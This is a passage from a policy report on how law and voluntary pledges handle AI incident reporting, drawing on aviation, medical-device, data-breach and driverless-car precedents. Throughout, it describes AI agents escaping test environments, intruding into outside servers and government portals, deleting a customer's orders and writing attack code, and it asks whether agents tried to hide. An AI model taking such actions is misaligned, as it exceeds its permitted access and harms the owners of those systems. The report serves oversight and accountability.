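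A prosecutor might cite OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber tests despite earlier warnings as evidence of recklessness, meaning that the company knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. But some parts of the American law that punish reckless damage still require the access to be intentional. The case would be stronger if managers had known that an agent was inside a stranger's server and let it continue.

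Legislators could make it a crime to recklessly run an AI agent that breaks into someone's computer. This would fill a gap in hacking law, but it would punish the intrusion rather than the failure to report it, and it might give developers another reason not to report.

### Consumer law and public nuisance

Consumer protection law mainly deals with what companies tell their customers. Services Australia complains that OpenAI gave it too little information and gave it too late, not that an advertisement misled it. California's case relies partly on assurances OpenAI gave about monitoring and secure testing. A developer that had given no assurances would be harder to sue on that ground, even if its tests were more dangerous.

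The penalties also fit reporting failures badly. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading messages instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation. Counting messages would make the fine depend on how often a company advertised its safety, and hardly at all on how many intrusions it concealed.

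The public nuisance claim may be more useful. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as clean air or a passable road, and a court can order the defendant to remove the cause. A judge could order OpenAI to improve its test environments and might require it to report future escapes to the state. But the state would first have to show that unsafe testing interferes with such a right, and any order would bind only OpenAI.

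General law is also slow. California filed its suit four months after the Hugging Face attack, and a judgment could take years. The suit's main result so far is that Bonta's office learned of more than 80 incidents.

### Companies based abroad

A fine works only if the authority can collect it. Large American developers have customers, offices and bank accounts in Europe, so the Commission can make them pay. A developer that refuses risks losing its European sales. The AI Act also requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market there, so the Commission has someone to send questions to.

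The threat of a fine is much weaker for a developer without assets or customers in the EU. Courts usually will not collect a penalty owed to another country's government, so a California judgment would probably be hard to collect in China. If a foreign developer as large as Halden had a 10 percent chance of being caught, and the Commission then had a 10 percent chance of collecting the $600 million, the expected fine would be $6 million, compared with $60 million if collection were certain.

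Violations are also harder to detect when the company is in another country. The Commission can demand the company's logs but cannot easily search its offices, and the company's own government may forbid it to hand over the data. Withdrawing a model from sale has little effect once people have downloaded its weights.

Authorities can put more pressure on cloud providers that sell access to foreign models, because these companies have local offices and revenue. A regulator could forbid them to host a model whose developer had concealed an incident. The developer would then lose paying customers, although people could still run private copies of the model.

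## What makes companies report candidly?

Suppose Halden, the invented developer whose agent deleted 400 of Brightwater's orders, writes in its report that an engineer noticed the old password in March and left it there. Other developers who read that would know to search their own test environments for forgotten passwords. But Brightwater's lawyers would use that sentence to show that Halden knew about the danger. If Halden's lawyers change it to "the agent obtained a valid credential", the report is still true, but nobody learns much from it.

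Hoefer expects courts to use incident records to distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. Once developers have read about Halden's password, the next company to make the same mistake can hardly claim it was unforeseeable. That is good for safety, but it gives the whole industry a reason to prefer vague reports. Arnold and Llerena add that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

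### Aviation's limited immunity

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned only its own pilots. In December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both flights among the events that led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

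The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in April 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began receiving the reports instead. If a pilot reports breaking a rule, the FAA may still find a violation, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension as long as the case meets four conditions:

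- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she "became aware or should have been aware" of it.

Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA removes everything that identifies the pilot, returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of submission, and destroys the original. It received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

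These figures show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers, but not how much of this is due to the immunity or how much safer flying became as a result. Denmark offers slightly better evidence. Before August 2001, a Danish pilot's report could appear in a newspaper or lead to a prosecution. A new law made reporting compulsory and barred officials from disclosing reports or prosecuting people based on what they had reported. According to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75 percent. The Danish authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

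This before-and-after comparison comes from the agency that ran the system, and it cannot show which of the three changes mattered because they all came at once. It does suggest that immunity can work together with a legal duty to report.

The aviation model fits AI developers imperfectly. The FAA's waiver protects a person from losing a licence, while an AI company mainly fears lawsuits and bad publicity. An engineer at that company has more to fear from an employer than from the state. AI reports are also hard to make anonymous. A pilot's report is hard to trace because it is one of about 100,000 a year, but anyone who follows the news would recognise the company whose agent filed visa applications. If an authority destroyed the original records, as NASA does, investigators could not consult them after a similar failure.

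### Why device makers report late

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on manufacturers to tell it when medical devices fail. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied ten devices and found in *Medical Devices* (1987) that hospital staff told the manufacturers about only 51 percent of the problems. Most of the remaining information never reached the government. GAO's *Medical Devices: The Public Health at Risk* reports that in a study of ten hospitals, the FDA was aware of less than 1 percent of the problems.

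A legal duty to report did not by itself ensure candid reporting. GAO (1989) found that since 1985, only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report had done so in any given year. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and GAO could not accurately determine how many were breaking the rule. Similarly, an authority that receives no reports from an AI developer cannot tell from that alone whether the developer had nothing to report or broke the rule.

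Congress strengthened the medical device reporting law in 1990, and manufacturers filed almost four times as many reports over the next four fiscal years as in the previous four. But GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) concluded that the FDA did not systematically ensure that anyone dealt with the reported problems promptly, so the system still did not provide an early warning.

More recent data come from Alexander Everhart and colleagues, who examined every first report that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Physician's Weekly puts the total at about 4.4 million reports from 3,028 manufacturers, including 13,587 reports of deaths. The companies filed 71 percent of all the reports within the 30 days allowed. *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that 13.6 percent were late, and that more than two-thirds of those came over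 six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The remaining reports had missing or invalid dates.

Three manufacturers accounted for about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025). This is encouraging for AI incident reporting, because an authority supervising a handful of frontier developers could individually inspect those that report late.

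Reports could be lost between business and government, as they are between hospital and government, when other businesses run a developer's AI system. Suppose a pharmacy's staff, the pharmacy chain and the developer each pass on 51 percent of the problems they hear about. The authority would learn of about 13 percent. Direct reports from users would remove some of these steps. Fewer reports should be lost from a developer's own tests, because software can search the logs for an intrusion, while a nurse has to notice a faulty pump and find time to report it.

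Even reports filed on time have limits. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial by researchers who call the FDA's database a "useful adjunct" to active surveillance, in which officials look for problems in routine health records. The equivalent for AI would be regular searches of developers' network records.

### Do breach notification laws reduce identity theft?

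Data breach laws are the best test of whether compulsory disclosure reduces harm, because American states adopted them at different times. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Using half-yearly data from all 50 states for 2002 to 2009, they compared changes in identity theft in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not, while allowing for income, unemployment and nationwide trends. They relied on victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and many victims never complain.

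*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) covers about 20 years and examines the laws' provisions separately. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a combination of other states whose earlier identity theft rates followed a similar path.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator | Down about 10% |
| The law also covers breaches of encrypted data | Down about 10% |
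| Companies must notify the people affected, or those people can sue | Down about 3–5% |
| Companies must disclose even breaches they consider low-risk | Up about 5% |

Other researchers have found no benefit. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, report that the number and size of breaches did not fall after states passed these laws, and neither did later misuse of the data. The count of breaches could hide a real improvement because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, companies disclose more breaches once a law forces them to. But increased disclosure does not explain why misuse did not fall, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled".

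If the laws help at all, the benefit is probably modest and depends on who receives the notice. Kesari's results support telling a regulator and people who can protect themselves. He thinks provisions meant to punish companies through their reputations may backfire. For AI, this supports prompt reports to an authority and to victims such as Services Australia more strongly than immediate publication of every incident. The increase after low-risk disclosures is also consistent with an old worry that people stop reading notices when they get too many.

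Researchers will struggle to repeat such a study for AI. Identity theft produces many thousands of complaints a year in a large state, while AI intrusions are few and often hidden. The three state AI laws also use the same definition and cover the same few companies, so there is little variation between states to compare.

Romanosky and colleagues also record the objection that it is costly for companies to follow many different and perhaps conflicting state laws. This would burden a small AI company more than OpenAI, since the small company might have no compliance staff. But few small companies train models large enough to fall under the current laws, and a single form accepted by every state would remove most of the duplication. CISA's cost estimate for its much broader cyber reporting rule works out to less than $800 a year per organisation. Cost would become a serious objection if lawmakers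 extended full reporting to every business that runs an agent.

### Cruise's incomplete report

The closest precedent for AI developers is a US order on automated vehicles. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. In 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days.

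By mid-May 2022, companies had reported 130 crashes involving automated driving and 392 involving driver assistance, 273 of them from Tesla. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to rank companies, because it lacked mileage data and because some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. Counts of AI incidents should likewise be reported with the number of test runs.

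On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA the next day but omitted the dragging, which its staff already knew about, and omitted it again in its ten-day update.

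Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over the omission. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted giving NHTSA a false report. Losing its California driverless permits three weeks after the crash did far more damage. California's motor vehicle department cited both the safety of the cars and misrepresentations by the company as reasons. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

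These penalties show that an authority can punish a company for what its report leaves out, which matters because an evasive report is less risky for a company than not reporting at all. But Cruise's omission was discovered because there was video of the crash, an injured woman and several agencies asking questions. After an AI intrusion, the only full record may be the developer's own log. A form should therefore include specific questions, such as what the agent did after it got in and whether it tried to hide. A false answer to a direct question is much easier to prove than a misleading omission from California's "short and plain statement".

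### Designing a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. A law must specify what the safe harbour protects, against whom, and when a company loses the protection. The table compares two American arrangements with one that might suit AI developers.

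| Arrangement | What it protects | Against whom | When it does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports to NASA | The pilot, from a fine or suspension | The FAA | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, a recent earlier violation, or a late report |
| Cyber incident reports under CIRCIA | The report itself | Regulators and people suing the company | Officials or litigants get the same facts from another source |
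| A possible rule for AI | The report itself, and the developer from most of any fine for the incident | Regulators and, for the report only, people suing | A late or false report, deliberate or reckless conduct, or a fault the developer had already promised to fix |

If this rule were adopted, Brightwater could not use Halden's report in court, but it could still sue for its lost orders and demand the underlying logs and emails. Halden could therefore report candidly without creating evidence against itself, though it would still have to pay for the damage it caused.

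That leaves Halden with some reason to keep quiet. A law could go further and block the lawsuit as well. Halden would then report more readily, but Brightwater would bear its own losses while everyone else benefited from the lesson. If lawmakers want to protect developers that much, they should compensate victims some other way, for instance through compulsory insurance. IAPS proposes protecting developers only from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith, which would reward reporting without taking anything from victims.

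A safe harbour must not let companies escape punishment by confessing at the last moment. If a journalist has already called about an intrusion, the authority learns little from a report filed that evening that it would not have learned the next day. Aviation's ten-day deadline deals with this reasonably well. Cruise would have lost the protection however fast it filed, because its report was false.

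Developers need tests to improve and sell their models, so a reporting duty is unlikely to make them stop testing. Critics also fear that companies will test less to avoid finding incidents, but developers are more likely to keep running tests and stop reading the logs. The FAA's "should have been aware" condition would address this well. If the protection depended on when a competent developer would have noticed an incident, Halden would gain nothing by ignoring its logs. Officials would still have to decide what competent monitoring involves, and companies would argue about it.

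Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that the government gets information without punishing anyone for finding problems. That would suit minor faults found in tests, but not an intrusion into a hospital, which has to know who was in its systems.

### Who receives the reports, and who can read them

NASA's role in aviation suggests that voluntary AI reports should go to a body that cannot fine anyone. In the United States that could be NIST, which already accepts information about near misses. Companies would still report serious incidents to an authority that can compel answers. Halden would report the blocked login to NIST and the deleted orders to that authority.

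NIST would need a rule against passing reports on for use in enforcement, or companies would soon treat reporting to NIST as reporting to the enforcer. It would also need a way to get developers to make changes, since it could not order them to. The US National Transportation Safety Board has a partial solution. It cannot enforce its recommendations either, but the Transportation Department must answer them within 90 days and explain any refusal. AI developers could be required to answer NIST's alerts in the same way.

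Confidentiality also requires an exemption from public records laws, which otherwise let a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer request the report. California, New York and Illinois have such exemptions. But they also prevent anyone outside government from checking whether officials acted on a report, and GAO's findings about the FDA show why outside checks are needed. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full report confidential but publish a short account once the fault is repaired, with the victim's consent if the account names them.

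Some reports could help attackers, such as Halden's account of a model that wrote attack code for electrical substations. But the authority does not need the code to understand the danger. The report can describe the type of equipment and the model's level of skill, while Halden keeps the code in a secure place where officials can inspect it. The companies that make the equipment would get the technical details directly, as software makers already do when a researcher finds a flaw.

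A collection of AI incident reports would also be a target for foreign intelligence services, and perhaps for a badly contained AI agent. In January 2024 an intruder got into a CISA system that held the security plans and vulnerability assessments of American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied them, but it warned the plants that the intruder might have had access.

The best protection against theft is to collect less. The authority can keep only a summary and legally require the developer to preserve the transcripts, credentials and exploit code. It can also store company names separately from technical details and keep the most sensitive files off the internet. A thief could still learn something from the summaries, but that risk is smaller than the risk of leaving every developer and victim uninformed, because the faults exist whether or not anyone reports them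 to the government.

### Protection for employees

When a company does not report, an employee may be the only person who can. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate it. They need reasonable cause to believe the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

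Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover a small group of people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An earlier version included contractors and unpaid advisers. An engineer who maintains test servers might discover an escape before any safety researcher does, but may not be protected if their job doesn't include assessing its risks. California's general whistleblower law covers that engineer, but only for reporting a suspected violation of law.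 If an intrusion falls below SB 53's threshold, a company doesn't violate SB 53 by keeping it from the state. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident therefore weakens employees' protection as well as companies' duty to report.

The EU protects more people. Since August 2, 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may report directly to an authority, which normally has three months to respond, and may go public if the authority does not act or if the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to justify its decision. The AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. However, an employee in San Francisco probably could not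 use European law to get a job back.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information was involved.

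The researchers give a different account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) also presents both accounts.

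The two versions are partly compatible. An employee can share something for safety reasons and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and OpenAI's treatment of similar cases to judge what happened here.

SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is correct. As safety researchers, they may well belong to the protected group, but the law covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague, and METR is none of these. They would also have to show reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation or a catastrophic danger, and routine cooperation with an evaluator may not meet that test. The EU directive has a similar limit, unless the company has authorised the evaluator to receive whistleblowers'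 reports on its behalf.

AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about incidents that only they can see, and an employee's freedom to talk matters most for those incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that the companies have this control over all their incidents. That goes a little too far, since Hugging Face and the Australian prime minister both announced incidents themselves.

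The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because colleagues who do not know which message was unacceptable may send fewer. A legislature could reduce this uncertainty by protecting good-faith disclosures to any outside investigator a company brings in to examine an incident. The company could still forbid staff to share model weights, passwords or customers' data, as long as it put those limits in writing before the investigation began.

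## How wide is the gap between pledges and binding duties?

One way to measure how far a pledge falls short of a binding reporting duty is to compare its wording with that of a law and look for missing parts. This is easy but reveals little about how companies behave. Comparing what companies promised with what they later did is more informative, but it depends on evidence that the companies largely control.

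### Comparing the texts

The table checks two pledges and two sets of laws for the seven elements of a reporting duty. Only reports to someone outside the company count. The marks follow these rules:

- **Present:** an outsider who knew the facts could apply the text to most of the known incidents of 2026.
- **Vague:** the text addresses the point, but two honest readers could reach different answers.
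- **Absent:** the text does not address the point.

California, New York and Illinois share a column, which shows the mark that fits at least two of the three.

| Element | Paris Call | White House Joint Commitment | State laws | EU AI Act with its Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty holder | Vague | Absent | Present | Present |
| Trigger | Vague | Absent | Present | Vague |
| State of knowledge | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
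| Reporting clock | Vague | Absent | Present | Present |
| Recipient | Vague | Absent | Present | Present |
| Content | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Consequence of silence | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |

Some of the marks for the Paris Call are generous. It is vague about who should report, because policy makers, researchers and developers commit to reporting together and no particular party has to do it. Its only deadline is the word "timely", which at least rules out waiting a year. The signatories also see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, which a lenient marker might count as a vague rule on content.

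The Joint Commitment was not drafted as a reporting rule, and its column is empty because internal reports do not count. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its terms, under which a committee of each company's board receives reports from the internal safety team and the auditors. If those reports counted, the column would show a duty holder, a recipient and a vague trigger. But Services Australia would still have learned nothing about its Medicare portal from a report to OpenAI's board.

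On December 3, 2026, the White House published deadlines for the Joint Commitment, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines are for setting up teams, controls and audits, so they do not change any of the marks. In a separate statement in October, the task force demanded that developers disclose incidents.

The state laws get full marks, with some reservations. Only California's law is in force, and it does not define "discovering" an incident, so for now it is unclear what a developer must know before it has to report. California and New York do not penalize smaller developers that fail to report. It is clear enough whether most of the 2026 incidents had to be reported, because nobody was hurt and the models did not obviously deceive their developers, but lawyers could not agree about the Hugging Face incident.

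Much of the EU column depends on the Code of Practice. Meta did not sign it, and the Act alone leaves the deadline and content of Meta's reports vague and does not address the state of knowledge. Even for signatories, the trigger is vague, because lawyers disagree about whether an intrusion without injury or serious damage triggers the duty to report.

A clear reporting trigger does not necessarily produce more reports than a vague one. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, while a California official concluded that it did not meet the state's clearer and much higher threshold. When a company is unsure whether it must report and the possible fine is large, reporting is the safer choice.

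Much of the gap in wording was the signatories' choice. They could have filled six of the seven rows for the Paris Call with a few more sentences, and they could have written "72 hours" instead of "timely" without creating any legal liability. Only the last row needs a law, because no pledge can give a regulator the power to fine a company.

An even newer pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, would rate no higher in the table. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The signatories, who include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but LaCasse mentions no promise to report incidents and writes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

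### Scoring companies on their promises

The most thorough study of whether companies keep such promises examines the White House commitments of 2023. Seven American companies made them that July, according to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) broke the eight commitments down into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had taken them. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

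These percentages measure visible compliance, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, the same as one that left them unprotected. The researchers recommended that companies disclose verifiable details of how they meet their commitments.

One of the eight commitments was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangers such as attempts to get around safeguards. Outsiders can see that a company has joined a body for this purpose, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which four of the signatories founded that same month. But they can't see what the company shares there, so it could score well on this commitment without having told anyone about a particular incident.

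At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The number of signatories grew from 16 to 20, and 12 companies had published plans by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed those 12 plans against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors could have reached 52 percent.

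Most signatories kept their promise to publish something, but what they published was weak. These scores also measure only the quality of the plans, and a company may not follow even an excellent plan.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring incident reporting, because one of its indicators covers the topic. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The evidence on incident reporting includes Anthropic's promise to notify the US government about certain models and an agreement between developers to share information about threats. Neither shows that a company has told a government about an incident.

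### Testing the promises on 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised in 2023, and again in Seoul, to "work toward" sharing information. A company can work toward sharing information for years without sharing it, so none of the three clearly broke these promises in 2026, even though OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

The companies could have made a promise precise enough to score, such as telling a victim within 72 hours of detecting an intrusion or other uninstructed action. Of the five main cases of 2026, OpenAI would have met that deadline with Hugging Face and missed it with the Medicare portal. Outsiders could not score the Gemini intrusions, the visa forms or the Philadelphia tip, because the companies have not published exact dates of detection and notice. This test is harsh, since nobody had promised 72 hours, but it shows how little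 outsiders can check even when incidents are public.

The White House deadlines offer another test, and the first results will be due at the end of December.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's identity, if the company names it |
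| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Almost nothing, since the promise is only to aim |

LaCasse, citing the news site Semafor, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan more accurately describes the pledges as voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

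The companies also have a lot of freedom to choose their auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Joint Commitment does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the omission. Two developers could both meet the December deadline with audits of very different quality.

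### Incidents that no score can see

Scores based on public evidence miss every incident that a company keeps secret or never discovers. The share of incidents that reaches the public depends on two things:

*published ÷ occurred = (published ÷ known) × (known ÷ occurred)*

The first fraction on the right measures candour, and the second measures how well the company monitors its models. Suppose Halden's agents cause 100 incidents in a year, and Halden finds 80 of them and publishes 40. A competitor's agents also cause 100, but it barely looks for them, finds 10 and publishes all 10. The competitor has been fully candid, and its shorter list makes it look safer, but the public knows of four times as many of Halden's incidents.

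Outsiders normally know only how many incidents a company has published. OpenAI is a rare exception, and only because California investigated. The state's complaint counted more than 80 losses of control, of which OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27, or at most about 34 percent.

The second fraction is harder to estimate because even the company cannot count the incidents it has missed. Matias and Zhang say developers found some such incidents only after Hugging Face.

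Public evidence can also miss warnings inside a company. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pushed for faster testing. OpenAI had the best score in the study of the 2023 commitments. The report doesn't invalidate that score, which measured something else, but a government that had used it to decide which company to watch would have overlooked OpenAI.

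Each company's auditor could supply part of the missing information by publishing how many incidents the company knew about and how many it had disclosed. Anyone could then calculate the share disclosed without learning the details of any incident.

### The criticism of the Paris Call

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Paris Call is too weak, Stanciuc reported the day after the signing. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk and no penalties.

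CeSIA had been campaigning for such limits for more than a year before Macron hosted the Paris meeting. In September 2025 it helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), which urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. The campaigners warned that the world faced growing dangers without binding international rules. A year later, about six weeks before the meeting, CeSIA and two other groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems.

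The complaint about penalties is correct, but a small penalty would add little because a large developer could treat a fine like California's $1 million maximum as a minor expense.

The complaint about limits matters less for incident reporting, because governments can require reports of break-ins without first agreeing on how powerful a model may become. A shared limit would give them a clear trigger for requiring reports. But the Red Lines campaign is concerned with the most severe risks to humanity, and the Medicare intrusion was nowhere near that level. If governments required reports only when a model crossed such a limit, they would miss intrusions like this one and repeat the main fault of the state laws.

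Other critics object to relying on pledges at all. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Liability alone would not help a victim that never learned of a break-in.

### The case for pledges

Neither the Joint Commitment nor the Paris Call has a usable reporting rule yet, though supporters say that pledges are quick. The six companies signed the Joint Commitment 70 days after OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face, and the Paris Call followed 41 days later. In the same period, the British government only tabled an amendment to a bill. The White House published deadlines for the Joint Commitment 65 days after it was signed. The laws in California and the EU were already in force when the attack happened.

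Pledges can also bring in companies and states that would reject a treaty. Meta refused to sign either the EU's Code or the Paris Call but signed the Joint Commitment. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start". However, the Joint Commitment does not commit Meta to reporting incidents to anyone outside the company, while the EU's law applies to Meta whether it agrees or not.

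The argument is much stronger for states, because no court can make the US government warn Australia about an American company's AI agent. So far, though, the pledges with the most support have covered incidents the least. The United States and China both endorsed the G20 principles, which do not mention incident reporting, and neither signed the Paris Call.

The best argument for pledges is that some have led to laws. Anthropic published its first policy for managing severe risks in September 2023. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to write similar policies, and California and the EU's Code later made such policies a formal requirement. As Stelling and colleagues point out, these rules now use the companies' frameworks as a regulatory tool. Legislators could see what the policies looked like before requiring them, and a company that had already written one had less reason to object.

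The European Commission proposed a duty to report serious incidents in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House and Hiroshima pledges. In the United States, companies promised in 2023 to work toward sharing information with governments, but more than three years later Congress still has not required them to report incidents.

A pledge may even delay a law by making it seem less urgent. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes, but Free Press Journal reports that the document leaves room for its terms to become law. The pledges have not ended the debate. In early December 2026, Bill Gates asked Congress for a law with compulsory safety disclosures and a dedicated AI regulator, according to LaCasse. The evidence so far does not show whether the Joint Commitment has made a federal law more or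 less likely.

One of its terms could be useful in court. According to the text that Free Press Journal quotes, the companies promised controls to stop their models from hacking or from entering computer systems when nobody meant them to. If a company's agent breaks into another organisation, a state attorney general would first have to find out, but might then cite that promise as an assurance the company failed to honour, much as California has done with OpenAI's earlier statements about its safeguards.

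### When a pledge produces more reports than a law

A law that covers very few events can produce fewer reports than a pledge that companies often break. Suppose developers have 400 faults a year, two of which kill or seriously injure somebody. A law that requires reports of only those two would produce two reports even if every company obeyed it, while a pledge to report all 400 would produce 20 even if companies reported only 5 percent of the faults.

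California's law was in force throughout 2026, but Fischer and Presta found no breakout that clearly met its definition. That year, OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 cases and Anthropic disclosed four intrusions from its own test runs, mostly without any clear legal duty to do so. Cal OES may also have received confidential reports, and investigations and bad publicity probably encouraged some of the voluntary disclosures.

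This is a better argument for lowering the law's threshold than for relying on pledges. If a law covered all 400 faults and companies reported only half of them, there would be 200 reports. The companies would also have less freedom to choose which faults to report. Under the pledge, the 20 they reported would probably be the least embarrassing, or the ones a victim had already noticed.
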